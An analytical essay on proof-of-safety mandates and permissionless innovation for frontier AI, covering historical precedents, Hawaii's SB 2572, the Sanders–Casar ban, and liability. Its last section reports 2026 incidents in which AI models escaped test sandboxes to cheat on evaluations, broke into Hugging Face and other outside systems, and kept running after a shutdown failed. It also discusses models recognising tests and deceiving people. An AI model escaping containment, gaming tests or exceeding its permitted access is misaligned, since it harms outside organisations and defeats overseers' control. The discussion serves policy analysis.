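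The 4 false alarms among the 88 cases, or about 5%, don't show how often precautionary rules in general are false alarms. The 88 were cases that somebody had complained about, so the list leaves out both the rules nobody disputed and the harmless products that nobody remembers losing. The definition of a false alarm is also narrow, because it leaves out the costs of trade-offs, which Sunstein and the economists care about most. Germany's nuclear exit would not count as a false alarm by this definition, because reactors can melt down, yet it probably did more harm than good. Cases on which scientists still disagree might also be counted as false alarms later.

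The chapter shows that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable. In 2007, Hansen, Tickner and a third colleague had drawn a broader conclusion from the same 88 cases: that fear of false alarms is not a reasonable argument against using the precautionary principle. The chapter gives much less support to that conclusion.

Dickinson has the opposite selection problem. He describes a recurring cycle in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it and finally pass laws against it. His examples include the printing press, novels, comic books, film, radio, cable television and video games. Nearly all are media, and people usually feared they would corrupt their audience. Someone who knew only these examples would expect alarms about technology to be false, the opposite of what the European Environment Agency's readers would expect.

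The burden of proof may explain part of the difference between the two records. Officials who had to approve a drug before its sale could be blamed for approving a harmful one, so they may have been too strict. With asbestos and lead, someone first had to prove harm, and governments waited decades to act.

### The internet and a law about tape recorders

Thierer's favourite example of permissionless innovation is the internet, whose benefits are hard to dispute. Nobody needed a licence to open an online shop or launch a search engine. Winter and Bullock, who favour preparing for AI regulation, agree that the American government's hands-off approach to the internet looks good in hindsight.

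But the government also helped the internet grow through funding and regulation. The Pentagon paid for the ARPANET, the network from which the internet developed, and the National Science Foundation later paid for the main connections between universities. In 1993 a publicly funded centre at the University of Illinois released Mosaic, the browser that made the web popular. American regulators required telephone companies to let customers attach their own equipment, which came to include modems, and exempted online services from the per-minute charges that long-distance companies paid. These rules were part of the reason start-ups didn't need the telephone companies' permission.

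Congress then protected online companies from many lawsuits through Section 230 in 1996 and a 1998 law that limited their liability for users' copyright violations. American internet companies therefore grew up needing little prior approval and facing less liability than most businesses. Thierer's general case relies on courts to correct harms afterwards, so the internet is a poor test of it. It is unclear whether AI developers would get the same protection, because Section 230 covers material that someone else provides, and a model produces its own text.

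Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, thinks the largest internet companies are American less because of light regulation, a popular explanation, than because of other factors, such as Europe's fragmented market, shallower capital markets and harsh bankruptcy laws, and America's success in attracting skilled immigrants. The timing partly supports her, because Google, Amazon and Facebook dominated their markets long before the GDPR. Europe did have a weaker data protection law from 1995, but in 2000 it also gave websites conditional protection from liability for material their users posted.

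The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 is a better example of a law that came too early. Record companies feared that digital tape recorders would let people make unlimited perfect copies of music. Congress required manufacturers to build in a system that blocked copies of copies, and to pay a royalty on each recorder and blank tape. Few households bought these recorders. People copied music with personal computers instead, and Winter and Bullock say the computer made the act mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the Rio, an early MP3 player, was outside the act because it took its music from computer hard drives, which the act did not cover.

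The act failed because it covered only a specific type of machine. An AI rule that applied only to models trained above a computing threshold could fail in the same way if developers found a way to build dangerous models with less computing power. But the act's failure did little harm. Because Congress had exempted computers, the law imposed a small tax on a product few people wanted and did not restrict the product that replaced it. The danger was also financial rather than physical, since the record companies were worried about lost sales.

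Section 230 was also an early law about a new technology. Congress wrote it when most Americans had never been online, and Thierer counts it among the reasons for the internet's success. The problem with the 1992 act was therefore its content as well as its timing.

### Why the record is incomplete

People on both sides chose most of these cases because they supported a conclusion, but even a neutral historian would struggle to assemble a complete record. The victims of a dangerous product eventually become visible, but when a government blocks a product, nobody finds out what it would have done, so a successful precaution looks the same as an unnecessary one. This is why the evidence for missed harms consists mainly of case histories, while the evidence for losses from precaution consists mainly of estimates from models. The models can measure some of the benefits people lost, but they rarely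 include the disasters that a rule prevented, and neither the Japanese studies nor the app study includes them.

A technology can be hard to judge even when the facts are known. The OECD imagines a regulator with modern scientific knowledge deciding whether to approve the first steam engine. Steam power led to climate change and modern warfare, but also helped lift much of humanity out of poverty. The OECD thinks the regulator should avoid a simple yes or no, and might approve the engine with periodic reviews or begin with small trials. This approach would have made sense for boiler explosions, which were common and soon noticed, but a small trial would have revealed nothing about the climate.

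The most serious gap concerns total loss. Winter and Bullock rely on the observation that new technologies have typically benefited society in the long run. Suppose humanity has introduced 100 powerful technologies and survived them all. If each had carried a 3% risk of extinction, the chance of surviving all 100 would have been 0.97<sup>100</sup>, or about 5%. The record is therefore reasonable evidence against risks much above 3% for each technology, but we cannot use it to distinguish a risk of 1% from zero. The evidence may be even weaker than that, because anyone alive to look back will see an unbroken run of survival, whether the risks were large or small. Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this.

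Past cases can therefore help estimate what a mandate would cost and how governments behave when a product needs their approval or when they must prove harm. They provide very little evidence about the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened.

### Drugs, reactors and software as models for AI

How much of this evidence applies to frontier AI depends on which technology it resembles. Of the cases here, drug approval has the legal procedure most like the example mandate's. The developer knows most about the product, must test it before release and bears the burden of proof. Delay can also lead to deaths. Peltzman's work and the studies of faster review are therefore the best available evidence on the losses the procedure itself might cause.

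But tests can reveal more about a drug than about an AI model. A trial of a few thousand patients works because patients react largely independently of one another and a common side effect will show up in the sample. No such trial can detect a 1 in 100,000 chance that a model will cause a catastrophe. The FDA also approves each drug for particular diseases, and the manufacturer may not advertise it for others, though doctors may prescribe it for them. A general-purpose model has so many uses that a developer could test only a small fraction of them.

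The harm that advocates of a mandate fear from frontier AI resembles a nuclear accident, which is rare and affects many people who never chose the risk. Regulators cannot wait for enough meltdowns to calculate a frequency, so engineers estimate how often each pump or valve fails and combine the results. They can do this because they understand how a reactor works and have long records for its parts. AI developers have no comparable list of parts with known failure rates. AI models can also spread in a way that reactors cannot. The Chernobyl accident spread radioactive material across Europe, but the reactor stayed in one place, whereas anyone who obtains a copy of a model can make more copies.

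Germany's nuclear exit did harm mainly because coal replaced much of the nuclear power and coal smoke kills people. An AI safety mandate would do similar harm if people replaced the blocked models with something more harmful. If they kept using last year's models, the main loss would be the delay in getting improvements.

Software is the most favourable comparison for permissionless innovation. A company that runs a program on its own computers can correct a mistake for every user within hours, and so can a developer whose AI model is available only through its own service. This makes many harms easy to reverse. Such a correction doesn't help once the public has downloaded the model, or once someone has used it to do something irreversible.

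The app study also covers a different kind of company from frontier developers. Half of the new apps disappeared because many of their developers were too small to bear even a modest cost. Frontier developers spend billions of dollars, so the cost of applying for approval is unlikely to drive them out, though a standard they could not meet would. Small companies that build products on frontier models would face a burden like the GDPR's if a mandate required them to prove the safety of every product, but not if it applied only to the underlying model.

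## The dispute over bills and proposals that would make AI developers prove safety

In 2024 a Hawaii state senator proposed making companies prove the safety of every AI product, regardless of who built the underlying model. Other proposals cover only very capable systems. These differ on who must be convinced that a system is safe, and one would impose a ban that no proof of safety would be enough to end.

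### Hawaii's bill

Senate Bill 2572, the *Hawaii Artificial Intelligence Safety and Regulation Act* (2024), would have written the precautionary principle into state law. Under the bill's definition, the government must take preventive action in the face of uncertainty, people who want to innovate must show that the innovation does not cause harm, and the state must regulate any activity that might seriously endanger people or the environment, "even if the supporting evidence is speculative".

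The third part is nearly the same as the version of the principle that Sunstein rejects, except that the bill requires the possible risk to be "substantial" and doesn't say that regulation must follow even if its economic costs are high. Sachs had complained that hardly anyone holds the view Sunstein attacks, but at least one legislator proposed it as law. The bill had no other sponsor.

Its main rule, a single sentence, forbids anyone to deploy AI products in the state without submitting "affirmative proof" of their safety to a new state office. The heading mentions prior written approval, but the sentence requires only that the proof be submitted. Read literally, it would let a company file a weak argument and start selling the next day.

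The state attorney general's department noticed this and recommended explicitly requiring written approval. It also wanted the bill to define "safe" as a judgement based on the levels of risk and harm and the potential benefits. That change would have had the office do a cost-benefit analysis, which Sunstein would welcome. The department also advised deleting a sentence that set a higher burden of proof for riskier products.

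Most witnesses at the hearing objected to the bill's breadth. In *Written Testimony of Douglas Murdock*, Murdock (2024), speaking for the state technology office he ran, pointed out that phones, cars and household appliances already contained AI. He expected that companies would have to update their filings monthly, weekly or even daily, and that the state could not find enough experts to read them. The department that would have housed the new office said it lacked the expertise too. TechNet, a lobby group for technology executives, said the bill could cover spam filters and that nobody knew what "affirmative proof" meant.

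Some witnesses, such as the insurer State Farm, wanted exemptions for themselves. But a trade association for market researchers raised the kind of problem Sunstein describes. Its members were using AI to detect fraudulent answers in online surveys, and the fraudsters were using AI too. A rule that delayed the detection tools would have hindered the researchers but not the fraudsters, who would have ignored it.

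The Senate's consumer protection committee deferred the bill on the day of the hearing, according to LegiScan's *HI SB2572* (2024), and it went no further. A House committee had already turned the companion bill into a proposal for a working group, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) records that this version also died. The sponsor, Mike Gabbard, tried again in January 2026 with Senate Bill 2923, the Hawaii Senate's *Hawaii Artificial Intelligence Safety and Regulation Act* (2026), which still did not define safety. Legilist's *SB 2923* (2026) shows no action after the Senate referred it to committees on 30 January. In July the governor instead signed the Hawaii State Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026).

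### Three narrower proposals

*Affirmative safety*, the paper behind the example mandate, would require developers to prove more than the example does, because its illustrative limits cover discrimination and misinformation as well as catastrophes. A developer would have to keep the risk of a significant, widespread increase in discrimination below 1 in 10,000, and the risk of an unprecedented concentration of power below 1 in 1,000. A model that was almost certain not to help terrorists could therefore fail because it might make hiring more discriminatory.

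In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms all people at nearly all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there was both "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". The second condition concerns consent, which Häggström also demands. In announcing the statement, FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, complained that nobody developing these systems "has been asking humanity if this is OK".

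The statement does not specify who would decide whether scientists agree. That is normal for a petition, but a legislature would have to choose who decides and how many scientists could dissent before there was no longer a consensus.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026 with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that a system counts as superintelligent if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. No evidence of safety could end the permanent ban, so only the part of the bill about other advanced AI resembles a proof-of-safety mandate.

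The definition had been broader three weeks earlier. Sanders and Casar's summary of the planned bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Frontier models already match people at a broad range of tasks, so that wording might have banned products that millions of people were using.

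The pause would apply to systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more computing operations. That threshold is low by current standards, since outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about twice that amount to train GPT-4 in 2022. The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system publicly.

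Developers could do nothing to shorten the pause. A president could prolong it for years by leaving the department's posts empty, while one who disliked the pause could end it by filling them quickly and issuing weak rules. Congress would assign the burden of proof but leave the department to decide how safe a system had to be.

Another provision concerns "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Roll Call describes a ban on systems that display these traits, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. The difference is important because AI systems can already deceive people. In a test before its 2023 release, GPT-4 told a worker on an odd-jobs website that it had a vision impairment to get the worker to solve a puzzle meant to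 keep robots out.

The proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | What it bars | Who must show what | What ends the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii Senate bill | Deploying any AI product in the state | Companies submit proof of safety to a state office | Filing the proof |
| *Affirmative safety* | Developing or deploying high-risk AI | Developers show a regulator that each risk is below its limit | Sufficient evidence |
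| Future of Life Institute statement | Developing superintelligence | Not assigned to anyone | Scientific consensus and public support |
| Sanders and Casar, ban | Developing or deploying superintelligence | Nobody | Only a new law |
| Sanders and Casar, pause | Developing other advanced AI | Companies apply to a new department once it has rules | A staffed department with rules, then a charter |

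Two other federal bills would assign the work of protecting the public to the government. Senator Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI, so developers could not end the moratorium by proving their systems safe. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) describes a bill by Senator Josh Hawley under which the Department of Energy would test the most advanced systems for dangerous behaviour. Developers who did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

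### Thierer's reading of the 2025 statement

Thierer called FLI's statement a plain application of the precautionary principle. He is right that it reverses the burden of proof, since superintelligence would stay illegal while scientists disagreed about it. But *The Proper Governance Default for AI* defines the principle as holding back innovations until their creators can prove that they will not cause "any theoretical harms", and FLI's standard is lower. The blogger Zvi, who signed the statement, writes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the risk of everyone dying should first become very low, but "Not zero".

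In the same essay, Thierer compares the two defaults for AI policy to a red light and a green light, with many hybrids in between. FLI's statement is arguably one of these hybrids. FLI begins by saying that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity, and asks for a red light only for superintelligence. That works if lawmakers can tell tools from superintelligence, but a system that helps scientists in every field may be both a tool and a step towards superintelligence.

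Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* raises a simpler objection, that nobody can ban something that does not exist, but governments have done so. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibited placing nuclear weapons in orbit before any country was known to have put one there, and many countries outlawed human reproductive cloning although nobody had cloned a person. Those laws were easier to write because everyone knew what a nuclear weapon or a cloned baby would be. Sanders and Casar changed their definition within three weeks, which suggests that superintelligence is harder to describe.

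### What a proof of safety would look like

When FLI published its statement, critics on internet forums objected that nobody knew what a proof of safety would look like. *Affirmative safety* concedes much of this. In 2024, frontier systems had few formal safety guarantees, and research into models' internal workings had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. Nobody knew how to guarantee that a powerful model reports its beliefs accurately, either. Behavioural tests are easier to run, but a model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested.

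Even without that problem, testing alone would take a very long time. If a model passes all of *n* independent tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate was below 1 in 100,000, a developer would need to run about 300,000 tests without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble the situations in which a catastrophe might happen, and nobody has a list of those situations.

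*Affirmative safety* suggests testing the developer's methods instead. Someone would train a group of models, which could number 100, to behave identically in a set of situations. Some would follow instructions sincerely, while an unknown number would do so only when they inferred that an evaluator was watching. The developer would then have to tell them apart by examining their internal workings. The testers would repeat the exercise in different settings.

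A developer that kept succeeding would have real evidence, and one that failed would know what to improve. The main weakness is that researchers would have made the models deceptive on purpose, and a model that became deceptive by accident during training might look different inside.

The developer could then combine several pieces of evidence, as nuclear engineers do. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that a model is deceptive, a 1 in 100 chance that the tests miss this, and a 1 in 10 chance that it then escapes its safeguards and causes a catastrophe. If the three are independent, the risk is 1 in 100,000, which is exactly the limit. But a model clever enough to fool the testers may also be clever enough to defeat the safeguards. If such a model always defeated them and caused a catastrophe, the risk would be 1 in 10,000, ten times the limit. The application could therefore depend on how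 closely the regulator judged the failures to be connected.

A developer could present a serious argument for safety, though a regulator would have to accept expert judgement at several points. Whether this counts as proof depends on the standard in the law. Critics were right to complain that Hawaii's bill set no standard.

### Ball, Tegmark and Howell on when to write rules

Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads FLI, wants governments to require approval for AI as they do for drugs, with companies making a quantitative case for safety to independent experts. Dean Ball, a policy analyst and former White House adviser on AI, opposed this in a debate with Tegmark in late 2025. He doubted that officials could design an approval system in advance for such a general technology.

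Wiblin, who interviewed Ball for a podcast, reports that Ball puts the probability of general superintelligence within 20 years at 80% to 90%, and is sceptical only of a godlike AI that can instantly do anything. Winter and Bullock thought that people who want to leave AI to the market usually doubt that it will become very powerful. Ball fits that description poorly. He argues for waiting because early rules are hard to change later and could cause the outcomes they were meant to prevent.

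Ball therefore judges bills by their content. He opposed California's SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Ball supports its successor, SB 53, a law that mainly requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents.

His point about early rules is good, and the 1992 law on tape recorders supports it. But waiting can also limit a government's later options. When Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976, companies were already selling about 62,000 chemicals, and the act left them on the market without requiring new evidence that they were safe. A legislature that waits until businesses depend on thousands of AI models may feel obliged to leave those on the market in the same way.

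Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues for case-based rules. Officials or courts would rule on particular uses and disputes, and the law would develop from their decisions. This approach suits problems that come up often and do limited damage, such as a lender's biased software or a chatbot's bad medical advice, because each decision makes the next one easier. It is a poor fit for catastrophes, since there may be no later case in which to apply the lesson.

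### Who has the evidence

One reply to these critics comes from international law. In 1995 New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to examine French nuclear tests in the Pacific. The court dismissed the request, but Judge Christopher Weeramantry argued in dissent that the party causing environmental damage may hold most of the information needed to prove it, and that the precautionary principle had developed to deal with this difficulty. Advocates of AI mandates likewise argue that developers should have to produce the evidence because they have the model, the training data and the test results.

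The argument that precaution reverses the burden of proof is not settled law. In 2010 the International Court of Justice held, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a pulp mill, that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden under their treaty. A national legislature can still reverse it, as it does when it requires drug makers to prove a medicine is safe before selling it.

Developers know more than anyone else about their models, which is a reason to make them produce the evidence, but not a reason to block a release when the evidence is inconclusive. A law could make developers hand over their results or submit to government tests, as Hawley's bill would, and still allow release unless the government found a danger.

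Advocates need a different argument to justify blocking a release when the evidence is inconclusive, such as that the harm could be large or irreversible. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report shows that disclosure alone will not always settle the matter.

### Research that moves abroad

ITIF (2026), a statement on the Sanders–Casar bill from a technology policy think tank that receives funding from technology companies, makes the two most common objections to restricting AI domestically. It says that the benefits of advanced AI are already tangible while many of the worst risks remain speculative, and that a ban would give China a strategic advantage without removing the danger, because China would not stop.

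The ban and the pause concern systems that developers have not yet built, so the tangible benefits of existing AI, which the first objection cites, are the wrong comparison. The benefits of future systems are predictions, as their harms are. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher who endorsed the bill and thinks that superintelligence could go either "extremely right or extremely wrong".

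The objection about China is stronger, but its strength depends on where the risk comes from. Suppose that American developers account for 70% of the yearly risk of a catastrophe and foreign ones for 30%, and that a mandate would halve the American risk. The total risk would fall by 35%. If researchers and investment then moved abroad and raised the foreign risk by half, the total would still fall by 20%. The total would rise only if the mandate made the foreign risk more than about 2.2 times as large. These figures are invented, but ITIF's claim that a ban would do "nothing" about the risk holds only if the shift abroad is very large or the American share of the risk is close to zero.

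Losing a lead could also be harmful in itself, for instance if a rival used advanced AI in a war. The calculation omits this harm, which worries many officials more than accidents do. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins superintelligence "wins".

How much research would leave the country also depends on what the law restricts. The Sanders–Casar bill restricts development, so a laboratory could escape it by moving abroad. The example mandate restricts release, so a company that moved its laboratory abroad would still need approval to sell its model to Americans, just as foreign drug companies need FDA approval. A release rule works less well against a model that anyone can download from a foreign website.

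Andrea Miotti, a supporter of a ban who founded the campaign group ControlAI, answers that all countries should stop developing superintelligence at the same time. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. That is true of countries that believe in the danger, but one that doesn't may see the treaty as a way for its rivals to hold it back. A government can also sign a treaty and secretly break it, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons programme.

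The other answer is for one country to act first. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, proposes that Britain prohibit superintelligence on its own soil and then build a coalition of states. The Sanders–Casar bill would similarly pause American development at once and direct the government to seek international agreements. Casar acknowledged that some people in the technology industry oppose a mandatory pause without such an agreement. A country that moves first gives up some bargaining power, but it shows more credibly that it believes in the danger.

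### Liability, voluntary promises and preparation

David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026 and still chairs the president's council on science and technology, wants product liability to discipline developers. When Anthropic and OpenAI talked of slowing down, he told them to go ahead. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he objected to what they wanted in return, including an approval process that would replace product liability. If companies did not want to build superintelligence, he wrote, they could simply agree not to build it.

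Sacks is right to worry that approval might protect the companies from liability. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of certain medical devices shields their makers from many lawsuits under state law. But Congress could require approval and still keep companies liable. A year later the court allowed a patient to sue over a drug's warning label even though the FDA had approved the label.

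From 9 December 2026, the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so victims will have to prove that the software was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. If a company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, a court can presume the defect. This addresses Weeramantry's worry about information without requiring approval, but only after someone has been harmed.

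Strict liability has supporters on both sides of the dispute. FLI has proposed a strict-liability bill, and Murdock told Hawaii's senators that he would prefer strict liability for anyone distributing harmful AI products, combined with a review of companies' internal controls. Strict liability would improve on ordinary liability for most harms, but no company can pay damages greater than its assets.

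The White House has relied on a voluntary accord with AI companies. Companies can accept voluntary commitments quickly, and governments can revise them easily when the technology changes. But a company may face no legal penalty for breaking them, and they don't cover companies that never signed. Casar had rejected this approach, saying that voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry".

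Winter and Bullock argue that governments should prepare before they restrict anything. They worry that people tend to misjudge exponential growth. The International Energy Agency, for example, spent more than a decade predicting that the growth of solar power would level off, while the industry kept growing by about 25% a year, a rate at which a quantity grows more than ninefold in ten years. They assume that transformative AI is a real possibility within about a decade. If governments start building capacity only when the risks and benefits are unmistakable, Winter and Bullock write, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed".

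Hawaii's hearing supports Winter and Bullock's plan. Several of the objections there concerned the state's lack of people who could judge a proof of safety, which would have made approvals slow or meaningless. Sanders and Casar recognise the same gap, but their pause would make developers wait until the new department had its staff, whereas Winter and Bullock would let developers continue while the government prepared. The choice depends on how much danger would build up in the meantime and how long a government would take to hire people whom AI companies also want.

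### Estimates of what AI rules cost

Critics of AI rules often cite large compliance costs. In testimony to Congress, Thierer said that Europe had "decimated" its technology sector by overregulating it, though, as Bradford argued, Europe's companies had other disadvantages. The R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* criticises American states for adopting general-purpose frameworks with broad compliance duties instead of targeting specific abuses.

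The best-known figure is a 2021 estimate by the Center for Data Innovation, part of ITIF, that the EU's proposed AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. A study for the European Commission had found that compliance could add up to 17% to the cost of an AI system, and the center applied this percentage to projected spending on AI. Researchers who had worked on the study objected that the 17% was a maximum, which applied only to high-risk systems and only to companies without a quality management system.

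The Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. If these accounted for 10% of spending, the same method would give about €3 billion, and less if many companies already had quality systems. Both sides had an interest in the estimate, since ITIF's donors would have to comply with the law and the Commission had proposed it.

Neither figure measures the cost of the example mandate, which would affect a handful of companies. For them, the delay would probably matter more than the expense of preparing an application. If an application cost $20 million and took three months, and the model would earn $10 billion a year, the delay would postpone $2.5 billion of revenue, 125 times the cost of the application. The postponed revenue overstates the loss to society because many customers would use an older model in the meantime, but it also leaves out benefits that customers would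 have received without paying for them.

### Which texts the two arguments reach

Sunstein's and Thierer's arguments are both strongest against Hawaii's bill. The duty to file proof is clear, but the bill also tells the new office to follow the strong precautionary principle in all its work. An order that delayed medical software or fraud detection could itself create a substantial possible risk, and the office would then have to act against its own order. Thierer's argument applies fully because the bill covers products that have been in use for years with little sign of serious harm. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected that the office would decide whether and when consumers could have any new AI tool.

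The Sanders–Casar bill gives clear instructions, so the paralysis argument does not apply to it unless its supporters argue that precaution requires it. Thierer's objection is strongest against the pause, which would stop every project above a computing threshold, regardless of its known dangers, and give developers no chance to show that their projects were safe. The permanent ban is easier to defend where it covers systems able to destroy humanity, but it would also cover systems that outperform people at most tasks, which is not a harm in itself.

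FLI's statement is less open to criticism because it leaves existing tools alone and allows for the ban to end. It still fails Thierer's test, which *The high price of regulating AI* describes as letting experiments proceed unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat. Someone who expected superintelligence in 20 years could deny that the threat was near-term, but someone who expected it in two could accept the test and still sign the statement.

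*Affirmative safety* gives regulators numerical limits and developers a way to meet them, so the paralysis argument hardly applies to it. Thierer has a good case against its limits on discrimination and misinformation, because courts and regulators can usually observe those harms and respond to them. Without those two categories, the proposal would closely resemble the example mandate, and the main practical objection would be that developers cannot yet produce convincing evidence that they meet such low limits.

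## What the record of frontier AI shows about learning from error

Permissionless innovation works when people notice errors while they are small and correct them in time. The case for a proof-of-safety mandate depends on there being a real chance of an error that nobody could correct. Frontier AI now has a record on both points. In 2026, models broke into the computer systems of outside organisations while companies and governments were testing them.

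### Tests that reached outside systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit flaws in software. It had tried to cut them off from the internet, but they found a way out and broke into Hugging Face in an attempt to cheat on the test. Hugging Face is an American company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models obtained passwords and similar credentials, a limited amount of internal data and four private collections of code.

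Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its models might be responsible until 20 July, a week after the intrusion had ended.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent (a model working on its own) use the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline. It repaired the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July, but the next day the models began getting out through another weakness. Thierer's example of useful failure was Edison's light bulbs, but an AI model, unlike a bulb, can find a way around a repair.

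Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It did not find the fourth, which dated from January, until August. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

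The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had a similar problem when it tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations. The institute has since stopped allowing internet access by default. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) notes that of the incidents companies had recently disclosed by mid-August, only OpenAI's involved a model escaping from a closed test. Testers can prevent incidents that don't involve an escape by checking the test's internet connection.

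By September OpenAI was noticing problems much faster. On the 20th another unreleased model escaped a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. The article also reports that an OpenAI agent had bypassed restrictions on an Australian government health statistics site in June, and that the authorities did not hear about it until September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen individual patients' records.

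OpenAI has since changed its procedures. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

### How the two sides read the incidents

Supporters of permissionless innovation can point out that the known damage was limited and mostly repairable. Hugging Face replaced stolen credentials, and OpenAI tightened its controls within weeks without waiting for a new law. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that AI safety requires open collaboration and "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". Sherman (2026) adds in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that an openly available Chinese model helped with the defence. A mandate that kept such models off the market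 could have left Hugging Face worse off.

OpenAI also stresses that it had switched off safeguards that its products normally have. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. This result is reassuring about ChatGPT, but the figure comes from OpenAI, which sells the product.

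Advocates of precaution pay more attention to how the errors came to light. In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Marcus complains that society is addressing AI's problems "with afterthought, rather than forethought". He also predicted more incidents of the same type, and the September escape proved him right. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated the July attack, calls it a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last. She also writes that it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

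That last judgement is hard to check because nobody knows what the other half would involve. The models coordinated an attack over several days, but they did it to pass a test, and seizing power would require far greater abilities. The incidents are better evidence about how quickly people detect errors. Permissionless innovation depends on prompt detection, which in these cases took anywhere from minutes to seven months.

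Advocates of the example mandate also have a problem, because it applies only at release and would have prevented none of this. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) emphasises that the harm occurred during research and testing, before the public had access to the models. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage in July. A mandate might even increase the danger, because developers would have to run more tests of dangerous abilities, often with the safeguards off. MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee how companies conduct such experiments.

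Both sides also depend on companies to describe their own mistakes. Platformer points out that American law did not require OpenAI to publish as much as it did. Anthropic wrote to Congress that its incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, meaning goals its developers did not intend. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company later backed away from this claim. A duty to report incidents and let outsiders investigate them would help reduce this dependence, and it would be much milder than a proof-of-safety mandate.

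### What outside assessors can establish

A regulator enforcing the example mandate would have to judge a developer's argument that its model was safe enough. METR has been doing something similar without legal powers. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study in early 2026 in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The study covered the agents these companies used internally.

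In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report*, which includes eight claims about misalignment and expresses their likelihoods in words. For example, the company considers it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe and pervasive misalignment that it has not discovered, and "somewhat likely" that it would prevent a catastrophe if they did. It lists several ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

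In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing.

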